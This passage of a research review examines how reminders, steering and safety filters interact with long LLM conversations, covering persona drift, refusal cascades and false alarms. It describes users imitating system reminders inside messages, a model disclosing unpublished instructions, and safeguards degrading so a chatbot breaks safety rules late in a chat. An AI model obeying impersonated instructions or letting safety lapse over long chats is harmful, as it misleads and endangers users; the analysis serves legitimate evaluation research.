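These figures are averages over all turns, including the three before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect on later turns. But the judge, OpenAI's o1, was shown GPT-4.1's reply as the ideal answer, so both measures favour replies that resemble GPT-4.1's, and the judge's scores are not an independent check. A third measure, similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's replies, fell slightly for the two smaller models and rose slightly for the largest.

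Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also a loose measure of whether a model has forgotten its goal. If a simulated customer breaks a rule by revealing a date of birth, the violation takes only a few tokens and may barely affect the average divergence. A simulated customer that follows every rule but writes in a different style from GPT-4.1 could diverge strongly throughout.

### Does a negative slope show that drift settles?

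Divergence went up and down in both tasks without growing steadily. To show that something holds it in place, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force, meaning that a model that has drifted unusually far tends to return. They estimate the equilibrium as −a/b, the level at which the expected change is zero.

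But b would be negative even if nothing pulled the model back. When someone rolls a die and gets a 6, the next roll is lower by 2.5 on average, and after a 1 it is higher by 2.5. The die has no memory and no force acts on it. In the same way, suppose that each turn's divergence is an independent random draw with variance σ². The slope is then

b = Cov(D(t+1) − D(t), D(t)) / Var(D(t)) = −σ²/σ² = −1

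and the estimated equilibrium is simply the average of the draws. The line also explains half of the variance in the changes (an R² of 0.5), because the change has variance 2σ² and the current value accounts for σ² of it.

The estimates are close to this. They seem to come from the rewriting task, since the levels match the ones reported there. In the carry-over equation, b equals c − 1, so each slope also implies a value of c.

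| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Implied carry-over c | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1. For two of those three, R² is 0.494, almost exactly what independent noise would give. Dongre and colleagues report that the slopes stayed negative when they resampled their data, but slopes from independent noise would usually stay negative too.

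A slope of −1 is only weak evidence that divergence doesn't compound. It fits a carry-over (c) near zero, where one turn's divergence has no effect on the next. But each fit seems to rest on only seven changes between turns, because all six reported rank correlations are values that seven points can produce. With so few points, an estimate of c can easily be off by 0.4 and tends to be too low, so a true carry-over of 0.5 could have produced similar slopes.

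The regression could also miss a slow upward trend. If divergence rose by 0.3 per turn, and random variation around that trend had a standard deviation of 4 (about what the fit for Llama 3.1 70B leaves unexplained), the slope would still be close to −1. The plots of cumulative averages can't rule out such a trend either. Each point averages all turns so far, so the curve gets smoother over time (by turn 8, the newest value is only an eighth of the average), and a steady rise would appear at half its true rate.

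Taken literally, the slope of −2.444 means that each deviation from the equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44, then 2.1, then −3.0. This growth contradicts the paper's theory, which assumes that deviations shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The slope is more likely an accident of a very small sample.

The theory itself has a gap. It says that the distance from the equilibrium stays below

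λ^t · (starting distance) + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

where ε is the largest random disturbance and δ is the average strength of the reminders. Reminders are supposed to lower the equilibrium when δ is larger than ε. But the second term is then negative, and since the first term shrinks towards zero, the distance would eventually have to be less than zero. Dongre and colleagues do call the result illustrative, and they don't claim that it describes every model.

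Reminders also did not always lower the estimated equilibrium, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The GPT-4.1 figures show how noisy these estimates are. GPT-4.1 is compared with itself, so its divergence should be about zero, and the paper reports elsewhere that it stays below 0.05. But the regression estimates its equilibrium at 1.8 without reminders.

The results show only that, in short conversations, these models' divergence from GPT-4.1 didn't obviously grow, and that reminders lowered it slightly on τ-bench. To show that something pulls a model back, researchers would have to deliberately push it away from its goal, for instance by planting an off-goal reply, and track how many turns it takes to return. The τ-bench conversations also left out one source of feedback, because the agent's replies were fixed in advance and couldn't react to a customer who had drifted.

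### A student who loses their symptoms

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a larger experiment in which drift did not stabilize before the conversations ended. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. One of the four, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also played the friend in every conversation. The experiment included 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, 14 from each role.

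After every four messages, four judge models read only those messages and rated 18 symptoms, for a total score of 0 to 54. The researchers then compared three kinds of reminder. The shortest was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. Another repeated the whole persona description. For the third, a separate copy of DeepSeek monitored the conversation, compared the latest ratings with the first, and wrote an instruction about whichever symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

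The first two kinds came either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The specific instructions came only when the total had moved that far.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline per rating after the second | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
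| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Two sentences, when drift is detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, when drift is detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift is detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Without reminders, the score was still falling at the end. According to the study, this doesn't directly contradict the equilibrium claim, because the experiment measured how much behaviour changed from the start of the conversation rather than distance from another model. The customer's goal also keeps coming up in a customer-service conversation, while the friend in this experiment never mentioned the student's persona.

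The score would have to level off eventually, since it can't go below zero. By the last rating it had already fallen by almost three quarters. If it settled soon afterwards, the drift would be bounded in Dongre and colleagues' sense, but most of the persona would be gone. The level at which drift settles therefore matters more to a developer than whether it settles.

### How long a reminder lasts

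The student experiment also gives unusually clear evidence on whether a reminder's benefit carries over. The program showed the model each reminder for one reply and then removed it from the conversation, so the reminder could influence later replies only through that reply or the friend's response to it.

Very little of each reminder's effect seems to have carried over to later ratings. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average between ratings when the model had just received the full persona, and fell by 5.2 points when it had not. With the two-sentence reminder, the changes were −0.6 and −4.8. The averages for intervals without a reminder include the drop at the start of the conversation, so they somewhat exaggerate the contrast. But repeating the full persona on schedule produced a statistically significant advantage over no reminder only at the third, fifth and seventh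 ratings, each of which came straight after a reminder. At the fourth and sixth ratings, the advantage was too small to pass the study's rather strict test.

This zigzag makes the fixed schedules look better than they were. The last rating came just after a reminder, so the student's final scores were measured at a high point. At that rating, the full persona was 5.6 points ahead of no reminder. If it was also 5.6 points ahead at the third and fifth ratings but had no lasting effect, the fitted decline would still be about 0.48 points per rating slower, which is more than half of the measured difference of 0.83.

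Persona drift persisted and grew, and one or two in-character replies after a reminder did little to restore the persona. If the model had mainly been imitating its latest replies, a corrected reply should have had a more lasting effect. But each corrected reply was outnumbered by a growing number of earlier replies that had drifted, so imitation isn't ruled out. The reminder in the coding sessions still worked 100 messages later, perhaps because its text was still in the context.

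### Timing and content

The study found that reminders triggered by actual drift worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule. They were also no less frequent. With the two-sentence version, the median conversation triggered the maximum of five reminders, while the fixed schedule gave three. Unlike a scheduled reminder, a triggered one also can't come before the persona has slipped.

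The reminders may all have come too late to prevent the steepest part of the decline. Without reminders, the score fell by roughly 8 points between the first and second ratings, more than three times as fast as afterwards. No condition allowed a reminder before the second rating, by which time the student had already written four replies, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier reminder would have helped.

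Extra reminders later in the conversation helped only a little. Additional runs used five scheduled reminders instead of three, so every second reply received one. Over the conversation, the score fell by about 12.7 points instead of 13.1 with the full persona, and by 14.4 instead of 16.0 with the two-sentence version. The researchers ran these conversations separately, so these small differences may not be due to the schedule.

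The reminder's content seems to matter more than its timing. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better overall than the two-sentence version, though the difference was not statistically significant for strong or moderate symptoms separately. For moderate symptoms, the two-sentence version had no clear effect. A vague reminder may be enough for a vivid persona but give too little guidance for a subtle one.

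The instructions about specific symptoms did far better than either, but the study treats this result as exploratory. The monitoring model worked from the same 18 ratings as the judges, so the student may have scored better on those ratings without becoming a more convincing character. The instructions also drew on the latest messages and came from a separate monitor, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of each advantage. For a simple application, the study recommends repeating the full persona on a schedule.

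### One reminder or several

A small pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no sign that several reminders work better than one, although they should if the effect of a reminder fades so quickly. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied conversations in which an assistant can gradually come to accept a user's unfounded beliefs. The researchers wrote nine simulated users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations. The assistant received periodic prompts to stay grounded in one conversation, a safety-minded persona once in another, and nothing in the third.

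Two OpenAI models judged all 27 conversations on a scale from −1 to 4, with higher scores for more endorsement of unsupported beliefs. Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.73. The p-value was 0.0078, and the smallest possible with nine pairs is 0.0039, so the effect must have been fairly consistent across the simulated users. But periodic grounding scored only 0.03 points lower than the persona given once, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18.

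With nine simulated users, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that repetition has no effect, but the interval suggests that it improved the score by no more than about 0.2 points in these conversations. Liu and colleagues gave each conversation a single score, so they can't tell whether the persona given once was losing its effect by turn 12. Twelve turns may also be too few for repetition to matter. The instruction also served a different purpose. An assistant that declines to endorse strange beliefs is behaving much as it was trained to, whereas a model playing a student with ADHD has to keep acting against its usual habits.

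The judges did not see the intervention prompts, but a simple classifier identified the condition from the assistant's text in 55.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. The judges might therefore have responded partly to a difference in style. Liu and colleagues describe the result as lower scores in a synthetic stress test and make no claim about real patients or finished products.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

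Anthropic uses such reminders in its Claude apps. Its published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026 and printed in *System Prompts*, lists six reminders or warnings that the company may send to the model. Most have names that suggest a particular kind of content, such as cybersecurity or intellectual property, but one is called the long_conversation_reminder. According to the prompt, this reminder helps Claude remember its instructions over long conversations, and Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

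The reminder still appears to be in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompt in English, includes a prompt dated 9 November 2026 that lists the reminder with almost the same description. Neither prompt includes the reminder's text or specifies how long a conversation must be before it appears or whether it stays in the history. The published prompts are also incomplete. According to Anthropic's overview page, *System prompts*, the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned, the model described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic does not publish.

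Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI companion, reports that the reminders appear without the user seeing them, either once the conversation passes a certain length or after an automatic classifier flags something. It says this happens mainly on claude.ai and not in the same form for developers who use Anthropic's API. The classifier detail is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its reminders can appear "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The rest is one user's account, and a model's description of its hidden instructions is weak evidence for them.

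Because the reminder is placed inside the user's message, a user could type text that imitates it. The published prompts therefore instruct Claude to be cautious about such text, especially when it encourages Claude to act against its values. They also include a statement that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. A model that is suspicious of instructions in the user's message might sometimes ignore a genuine reminder, but none of these pages contains data on how often that happens. Anthropic also doesn't publish figures on whether the reminder works.

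### What repeated reminders add to the context

A reminder that stays in the conversation takes up space in every later request. If a reminder of r tokens comes with every turn, then after n turns the context contains n·r tokens of reminders. The model reads all of them again at each turn, which over the whole conversation adds up to

r · n(n + 1)/2

tokens. A 200-token reminder repeated for 50 turns takes up 10,000 tokens at the end. The model will have read 255,000 tokens of reminders in total, although the cache makes most of that cheap.

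This growth has one advantage, which is that it can keep the instruction's share of the model's attention from shrinking. If a model spread its attention evenly over the text, an instruction given only once would get a smaller share as the conversation grew. But if the developer repeated a 200-token instruction after every 1,000 tokens of conversation and kept all the copies, together they would get about 17% however long the chat became. If only the latest copy remained, its share would still shrink, but it would always be close to the newest message.

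The old copies can contradict newer ones if the instruction changes. For example, a reminder from turn 5 to keep answers short would conflict with one from turn 30 to give detail. Two models in the simulated investment fund kept following an outdated goal in this way.

Deleting old reminders saves space, but it forces the server to recompute part of the cache. With Claude Fable 5.1, it can also make a request fail. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model's saved reasoning is tied to the exact text before it, so inserting a reminder and removing it on the next request invalidates that reasoning. For newer accounts, the request then returns an error unless the developer chooses to drop the affected reasoning.

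Anthropic's alternative, still a test feature, is a system message that applies to only one turn. The developer keeps sending the message as part of the history, but once the next user message arrives, the model no longer receives it and it uses no input tokens. Because the message carries the authority of the system prompt, it also avoids the confusion over who wrote it. *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, Anthropic's Korean-language prompting guide, recommends this method for a one-sentence instruction repeated after every tool result, so that the model receives only the latest copy.

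A reminder that disappears after one turn resembles those in the student experiment, whose benefit had mostly faded by the next rating. Removing the reminder keeps the context short, but the developer probably has to send it at every turn where it matters.

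## Safety filters and refusals that stay in the conversation

Safety filters act while a model writes a reply or afterwards, whereas reminders act before it starts. The main side effect of filters is false alarms, which are refusals of harmless requests. In a long chat, a false alarm does more damage if it makes later ones more likely, which depends partly on what the filter leaves in the conversation.

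### What a blocked reply leaves behind

Most filters use classifiers, programs trained to recognise risky categories of text, such as help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model and can stop an unsafe answer partway, and scans that block unsafe output in real time. A model can also write a refusal itself, because of its training. Two of Anthropic's guides for developers, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, explain what happens in each case:

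| What happens | What remains for the next turn |
|---|---|
| The model writes a refusal | The request and the refusal, as ordinary text |
| A classifier stops the reply | The request and an empty or unfinished reply, which developers should discard |
| The app shows its own message instead | The request, plus the message if the developer saves it in the history |
| Another model takes over | The request, the second model's answer and sometimes the start of the first model's |

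The last case depends on whether the app is set to display text as the first model writes it. If it is, the second model continues from whatever the first had already written. Otherwise that text disappears and the second model starts over. The second model usually can't read the first one's saved reasoning.

The change of model can also outlast the request that caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that in Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. For developers who have turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to it for about an hour. This record is another way for one turn to affect later ones, besides the text, the cache and the user. If a false alarm at turn 5 moves a 50-turn coding session to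 a weaker model, all 45 remaining replies could be slightly worse even if nothing sets off the filter again, though the loss doesn't grow from turn to turn.

OpenAI also changes models partway through some chats. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

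### Why Anthropic advises removing the refused turn

Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier stops a reply. They can remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic says that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". A September 2025 copy of the guide contains nearly the same advice and the same reason.

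This is the clearest official statement that one refusal leads to more, but the refusal itself is probably not the cause. According to Anthropic, the classifiers check everything the model reads at each turn, including files, search results and earlier messages. They may therefore trigger again after a switch back to the original model if the original request is still in the conversation. When a classifier blocks a reply before the first word, the model has no refusal text to imitate.

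A filter first switched on at turn 20 would presumably react to the same old message, so the later refusals don't depend on the earlier one, and this is not compounding in the strict sense. A harmless follow-up question can still fail because of something several turns back. Deleting only the refusal would leave the trigger in place, and a file that sets off the filter could keep doing so for as long as it stays in the context.

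Some harmless requests set off these filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the safeguards as intentionally broad and warns people doing cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches. It gives no false-alarm rate, and neither guide includes data on how often one refusal leads to another.

### Many false alarms without any feedback

Some false alarms are hard to avoid when real cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to find enough real cases. If a detector caught every such message but also flagged 0.5% of the others, it would flag about 50 ordinary messages for each real one.

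The 0.5% is an invented rate, as are all the rates in the following example. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless turns and that each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is then

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

All of this risk comes from exposure, meaning the number of turns, as with the independent errors described earlier.

Now suppose that the first false alarm raises the rate to 5% for the rest of the conversation.

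| Over 50 turns | Always 0.5% | 5% after the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 22% | 22% |
| Chance of at least two | 2.6% | 14% |
| Average number per conversation | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average rate at turn 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of another, if the first comes at turn 10 | 18% | 87% |

The first row is the same in both columns because the feedback begins only after a false alarm. A developer who only counts how many conversations have at least one false alarm would therefore miss the feedback. For most users nothing changes, but someone who gets a false alarm early is likely to get several.

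Usage records alone could also suggest feedback where none exists. If one conversation in ten is about a sensitive subject and has a false-alarm rate of 5% from the start, while the other nine never set off the filter, the average rate is again 0.5%. The rate after a first false alarm is again 5%, because only the sensitive conversations have false alarms. Distinguishing this case from real feedback requires altering the conversation history, as in the planted-error experiments.

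### Do refusals make later refusals more likely?

No published study seems to have isolated this effect for harmless requests by keeping the user's messages the same and changing only whether an earlier reply was a refusal. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark of long conversations and an experiment that put a refused request before another request.

For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 30 scenarios, each with 20 requests that are harmless in that setting, such as translating alarming sentences for a German lesson. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the requests in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, so it must have averaged about 51% over the last 15. The corresponding figures for Qwen2-VL were just under 40% for the first five turns and 27% over all 20. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to replies that stray from what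 the scenario calls for and then become context for later replies.

Missing context seems at least as likely an explanation. The model saw the scenario only at the first turn. At each later turn, it saw only the new request and at most four of its own latest replies. By turn 6, it could no longer see even its first reply to the scenario, and many of the requests look dangerous without that background. Later requests may also have been harder.

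Removing the context generally lowered full compliance. Outright refusals stayed about the same or dropped slightly for three of the four models and rose sharply for DeepSeek-Coder. If earlier refusals had caused most of the later ones, removing them should have reduced refusals much more. But removing the context also removed useful information about the setting, so the test can't rule out that earlier refusals caused some of the later ones.

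*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) asked nine commercial models for 60 critical opinions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. In one condition, the conversation began with an extreme request on an unrelated topic, which the models usually declined. In another, it began with a factual question on the same topic as the opinion, which they answered. The table shows how often the models then gave the opinion.

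| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After an answered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
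| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The last column comes from a separate run, where the rates for direct questions were within about two points of those shown. A prior refusal clearly lowered compliance in five models, raised it in two and made no clear difference in the other two. In the last column, an ordinary answered question lowered compliance in all nine models, and in five of the nine it lowered compliance more than a refusal did. Much of the drop after a refusal may therefore come from having any earlier turn at all, rather than from feedback.

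The second part of the study gives better evidence that refusals have an effect. Jordan took 399 cases from public test sets, each involving a request that one of six models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. None came from the sets of plainly harmful requests, and many came from collections of harmless prompts that only look unsafe. An earlier answered question made little difference to compliance with the next request, but an earlier refused request lowered it. Compliance was 5.5 to 25 percentage points lower after the refused request than after the answered question, depending on the model, and about 14 points lower on average (calculated from the study's figures). Even Opus 5, which gave more opinions after a refusal, complied about 17 points less often, though this is based on only 30 cases.

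These results make feedback plausible, but the user's earlier message could also be the cause. A model might be warier after a dubious request whether or not it refused that request. Each case also had only one conversation per condition. A cleaner test would keep the dubious request and replace the refusal with a neutral answer of the same length, much as Huang and colleagues did with ordinary replies.

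There is some causal evidence that refusals in the context make models more likely to refuse harmful requests. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which adding example refusals made models less likely to comply. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found a much larger difference in observational data. Harmful replies occurred in 54.7% of all test conversations but in only 6.64% of those that opened with a refusal. The paper attributes this difference to the refusal staying in the context, but a model that refuses a request immediately would probably have kept refusing it anyway.

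Fixed messages also leave out how users react to a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, people tend to escalate or stop replying. An angrier message might set off the filter again, so one refusal could lead to another through the user's reaction. People who leave would reduce the number of repeated false alarms in the records, because their conversations end before a second one can occur.

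### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Models can become less cautious as a chat goes on, so refusals do not always encourage more refusals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but break its safety rules after many more messages. Persona drift, which Lu and colleagues linked to harmful replies, may be part of the reason.

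Two months later, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reported further gains from training the model to connect a request with earlier warning signs. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are internal tests of deliberately difficult cases. The May report doesn't give the rates of safe responses before or after the training, so it doesn't show how much safety still weakens in long conversations.

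Other small tests suggest that context has a modest effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that acts when an internal check detects a request the model should refuse. The check detected 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after one harmless exchange on the same topic. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals of harmful tasks after one exchange with refusals at the end of longer runs. The rates differed by 0.063 on average across eight models, and the longer runs had more refusals in four models and fewer in the other four. The two tests were built independently, so the comparison is rough.

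The same cause could explain why refusals lead to more refusals and why safeguards weaken. If a model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, an early refusal would make it more cautious, while a long run of helpful replies would make it less likely to refuse when it should. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation for both effects on the same conversations. The tendency would affect refusals the model writes itself. A separate classifier doesn't imitate earlier replies, although the text it reads changes as the conversation grows.

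Efforts to stop the weakening could also cause false alarms, because a model that gives more weight to earlier warning signs can misread them. OpenAI now uses safety summaries, short notes about serious risks in earlier chats that the model can use in later ones for a limited time. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 OpenAI evaluations. OpenAI also found that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. A wrong note could still make the model overcautious in the next conversation, and starting a new chat would not remove the note.

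## What tests of single replies miss

Developers usually judge an intervention by its effect on single replies. According to Herbster and colleagues, nearly all published tests of steering work this way, and two of the three groups that followed steered models through conversations chose their settings from single replies. Such a test can't detect feedback, however many replies it covers, because feedback requires a history that the intervention has already changed. In a single-reply test, the history is either empty or was written by a person or an unmodified model.

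### A setting chosen on the first turn

Suppose that a developer can accept a loss of 10 coherence points and picks the strongest steering that stays within this limit on first replies, at a cost of 9 points. In the carry-over equation, those 9 points are d, the damage that each turn adds. The loss in a long conversation approaches d/(1 − c), which is 45 points if c is 0.8. To stay within 10 points in the long run, the developer would have to keep the loss in the first reply below

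10 · (1 − c)

or 2 points when c is 0.8. First replies give an estimate of d but not of c, so the developer doesn't know how much room to leave.

Tuning for the strongest acceptable effect leaves very little margin for error. Herbster and colleagues found that small changes in layer or strength made fixed steering much worse. For compassion, it worked best at layer 29, but at high strengths coherence fell severely beyond layer 30. If a history of steered replies acts like slightly stronger steering, a setting this close to the point where coherence falls could fail later in a chat. The two conditional methods worked over a wider range of settings, which may partly explain why they held up better over ten turns.

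### How far single-reply scores can mislead

The best evidence on the gap between single replies and conversations comes from a test that used no intervention. Laban and colleagues split each of 600 instructions, covering six tasks, into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

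Each model received the instruction in its original form, as a bulleted list of the pieces in one message, and as one piece per turn from a simulated user. The bulleted list checks whether cutting up the instruction lost any information. Every model attempted each version ten times. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Original | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
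|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, the score with the bulleted list was 95.1% of the original, so rewording explains little of the 39% drop in conversations. Models even had an advantage in conversations, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. The score in a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs grew by 112%.

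A follow-up with two models comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. After the last piece, the user restated the whole task in one message, so the model had the same information as in the bulleted list, but with the conversation still in its context. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The history therefore lowered scores by 14 to 18 points. It included the user's fragments as well as the models' own guesses, so the guesses may not account for the whole drop.

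Newer models do somewhat better. In a rerun by Laban's team, covered in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39% was relative to the complete instruction, while The Decoder describes a comparison with the pieces of the instruction given together in one message. Against that baseline, the original drop would have been about 36%.

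Single-reply rankings may not carry over to conversations either. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test, Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete tasks, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least when the tasks arrived in pieces. Training can reduce this drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small open models, using only the models' own single-turn behaviour as the source of answers, and concludes that this largely closes the gap caused by incomplete instructions.

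None of these experiments measures the side effects of an intervention. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code for the original test, though, so a developer could run it with and without an intervention.

### Earlier doubts about steering scores

Some researchers questioned steering results before anyone had tested steered conversations. Many early tests recorded which of two answers a model picked. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that a model can pass such a test and still not behave as intended. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes from its developers, and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model picked "yes" when given two options, but when it had to write its own answer, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

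A single reply can also make steering look weaker than it is. When Pres and colleagues steered the model to be short-sighted, it still wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so sampling again could easily have produced the opposite answer.

They proposed measuring how steering changes the probability of written answers that do or don't show the behaviour. On this measure, steering towards corrigibility made some unwanted answers less likely but did not make the wanted ones more likely. Herbster and colleagues cite the study as evidence that single-turn tests overstate the effect of steering, but it compared multiple-choice with open-ended answers, and its own method scores answers that GPT-4 wrote to single prompts. The study is good evidence that the format of a test matters, but it doesn't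 show whether side effects grow over a conversation.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and found that average scores hid large differences between inputs. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Steering also tended to work less well when they added an instruction to the system prompt or the user's message. By the tenth turn of a chat, far more text surrounds the question than in these tests, so first-turn results may not hold even without feedback.

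Later work tested open-ended replies and then conversations, but the cause of the results in the three steering studies of 2026 is unclear. For example, *DIAL*'s comparison with single requests can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of that history being steered.

### Crossing the history with the present

A test for compounding has to vary the history and the present intervention separately. For each scenario, the experimenter prepares 20 user messages and runs the first 19 twice, once with the intervention and once without. The model then answers the last message twice from each history, once with the intervention on and once with it off, which produces four replies to the same message.

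Suppose that the average coherence scores at turn 20, invented for this example, are as follows:

| History | Intervention off now | Intervention on now |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 90 | 86 |
| With the intervention | 80 | 70 |

Write Y(h, n) for the score, where h is 1 if the history had the intervention and n is 1 if it is on now. Three differences matter:

present effect, clean history: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 86 − 90 = −4

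history effect, intervention on: Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 70 − 86 = −16

interaction: [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = −10 − (−4) = −6

A test of single replies would find a loss of about 4 points, assuming that a longer context doesn't itself change the effect. The user loses 20 points, and the other 16 are the compounding, which comes from the intervention having acted in earlier turns. Because of the interaction, the intervention does more harm after replies it has altered (10 points) than after ordinary ones (4 points).

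The score of 86 comes from switching the intervention on for the first time at turn 20, a condition missing from the 20-turn steering test by Xenos and colleagues. If that score had also been 70, the intervention would work badly in long contexts, but its effects would not be compounding. The score of 80 comes from switching the intervention off at turn 20, which recovers only half of the loss in this example.

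The scores also give a rough value for carry-over. If the loss was already steady at 20 points by turn 19, then 16 of those points carry over while the intervention stays on, so c is 0.8. With the intervention off, only 10 points carry over, so c is 0.5. A single value of c can't describe both cases, and this interaction suggests that the simple equation leaves something out.

Repeating the four replies at turns 2, 5, 10 and 20 would show whether the history effect is still growing or has settled. The experimenter should discard the extra replies so that they don't affect the rest of the conversation.

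### Separating the text from the cache

With steering, the history effect can come from the words or from the stored states. To separate them, the experimenter takes the steered conversation, deletes its cache and has the model process the same text again without steering. The model then answers the last message as before. Suppose that the score is now 84 with steering off and 76 with it on:

| Path | Steering off now | Steering on now |
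|---|---|---|
| Text path | 90 → 84 (−6) | 86 → 76 (−10) |
| Cache path | 84 → 80 (−4) | 76 → 70 (−6) |

With these numbers, recomputing the cache before each reply would help, but most of the damage would remain because it is in the words.

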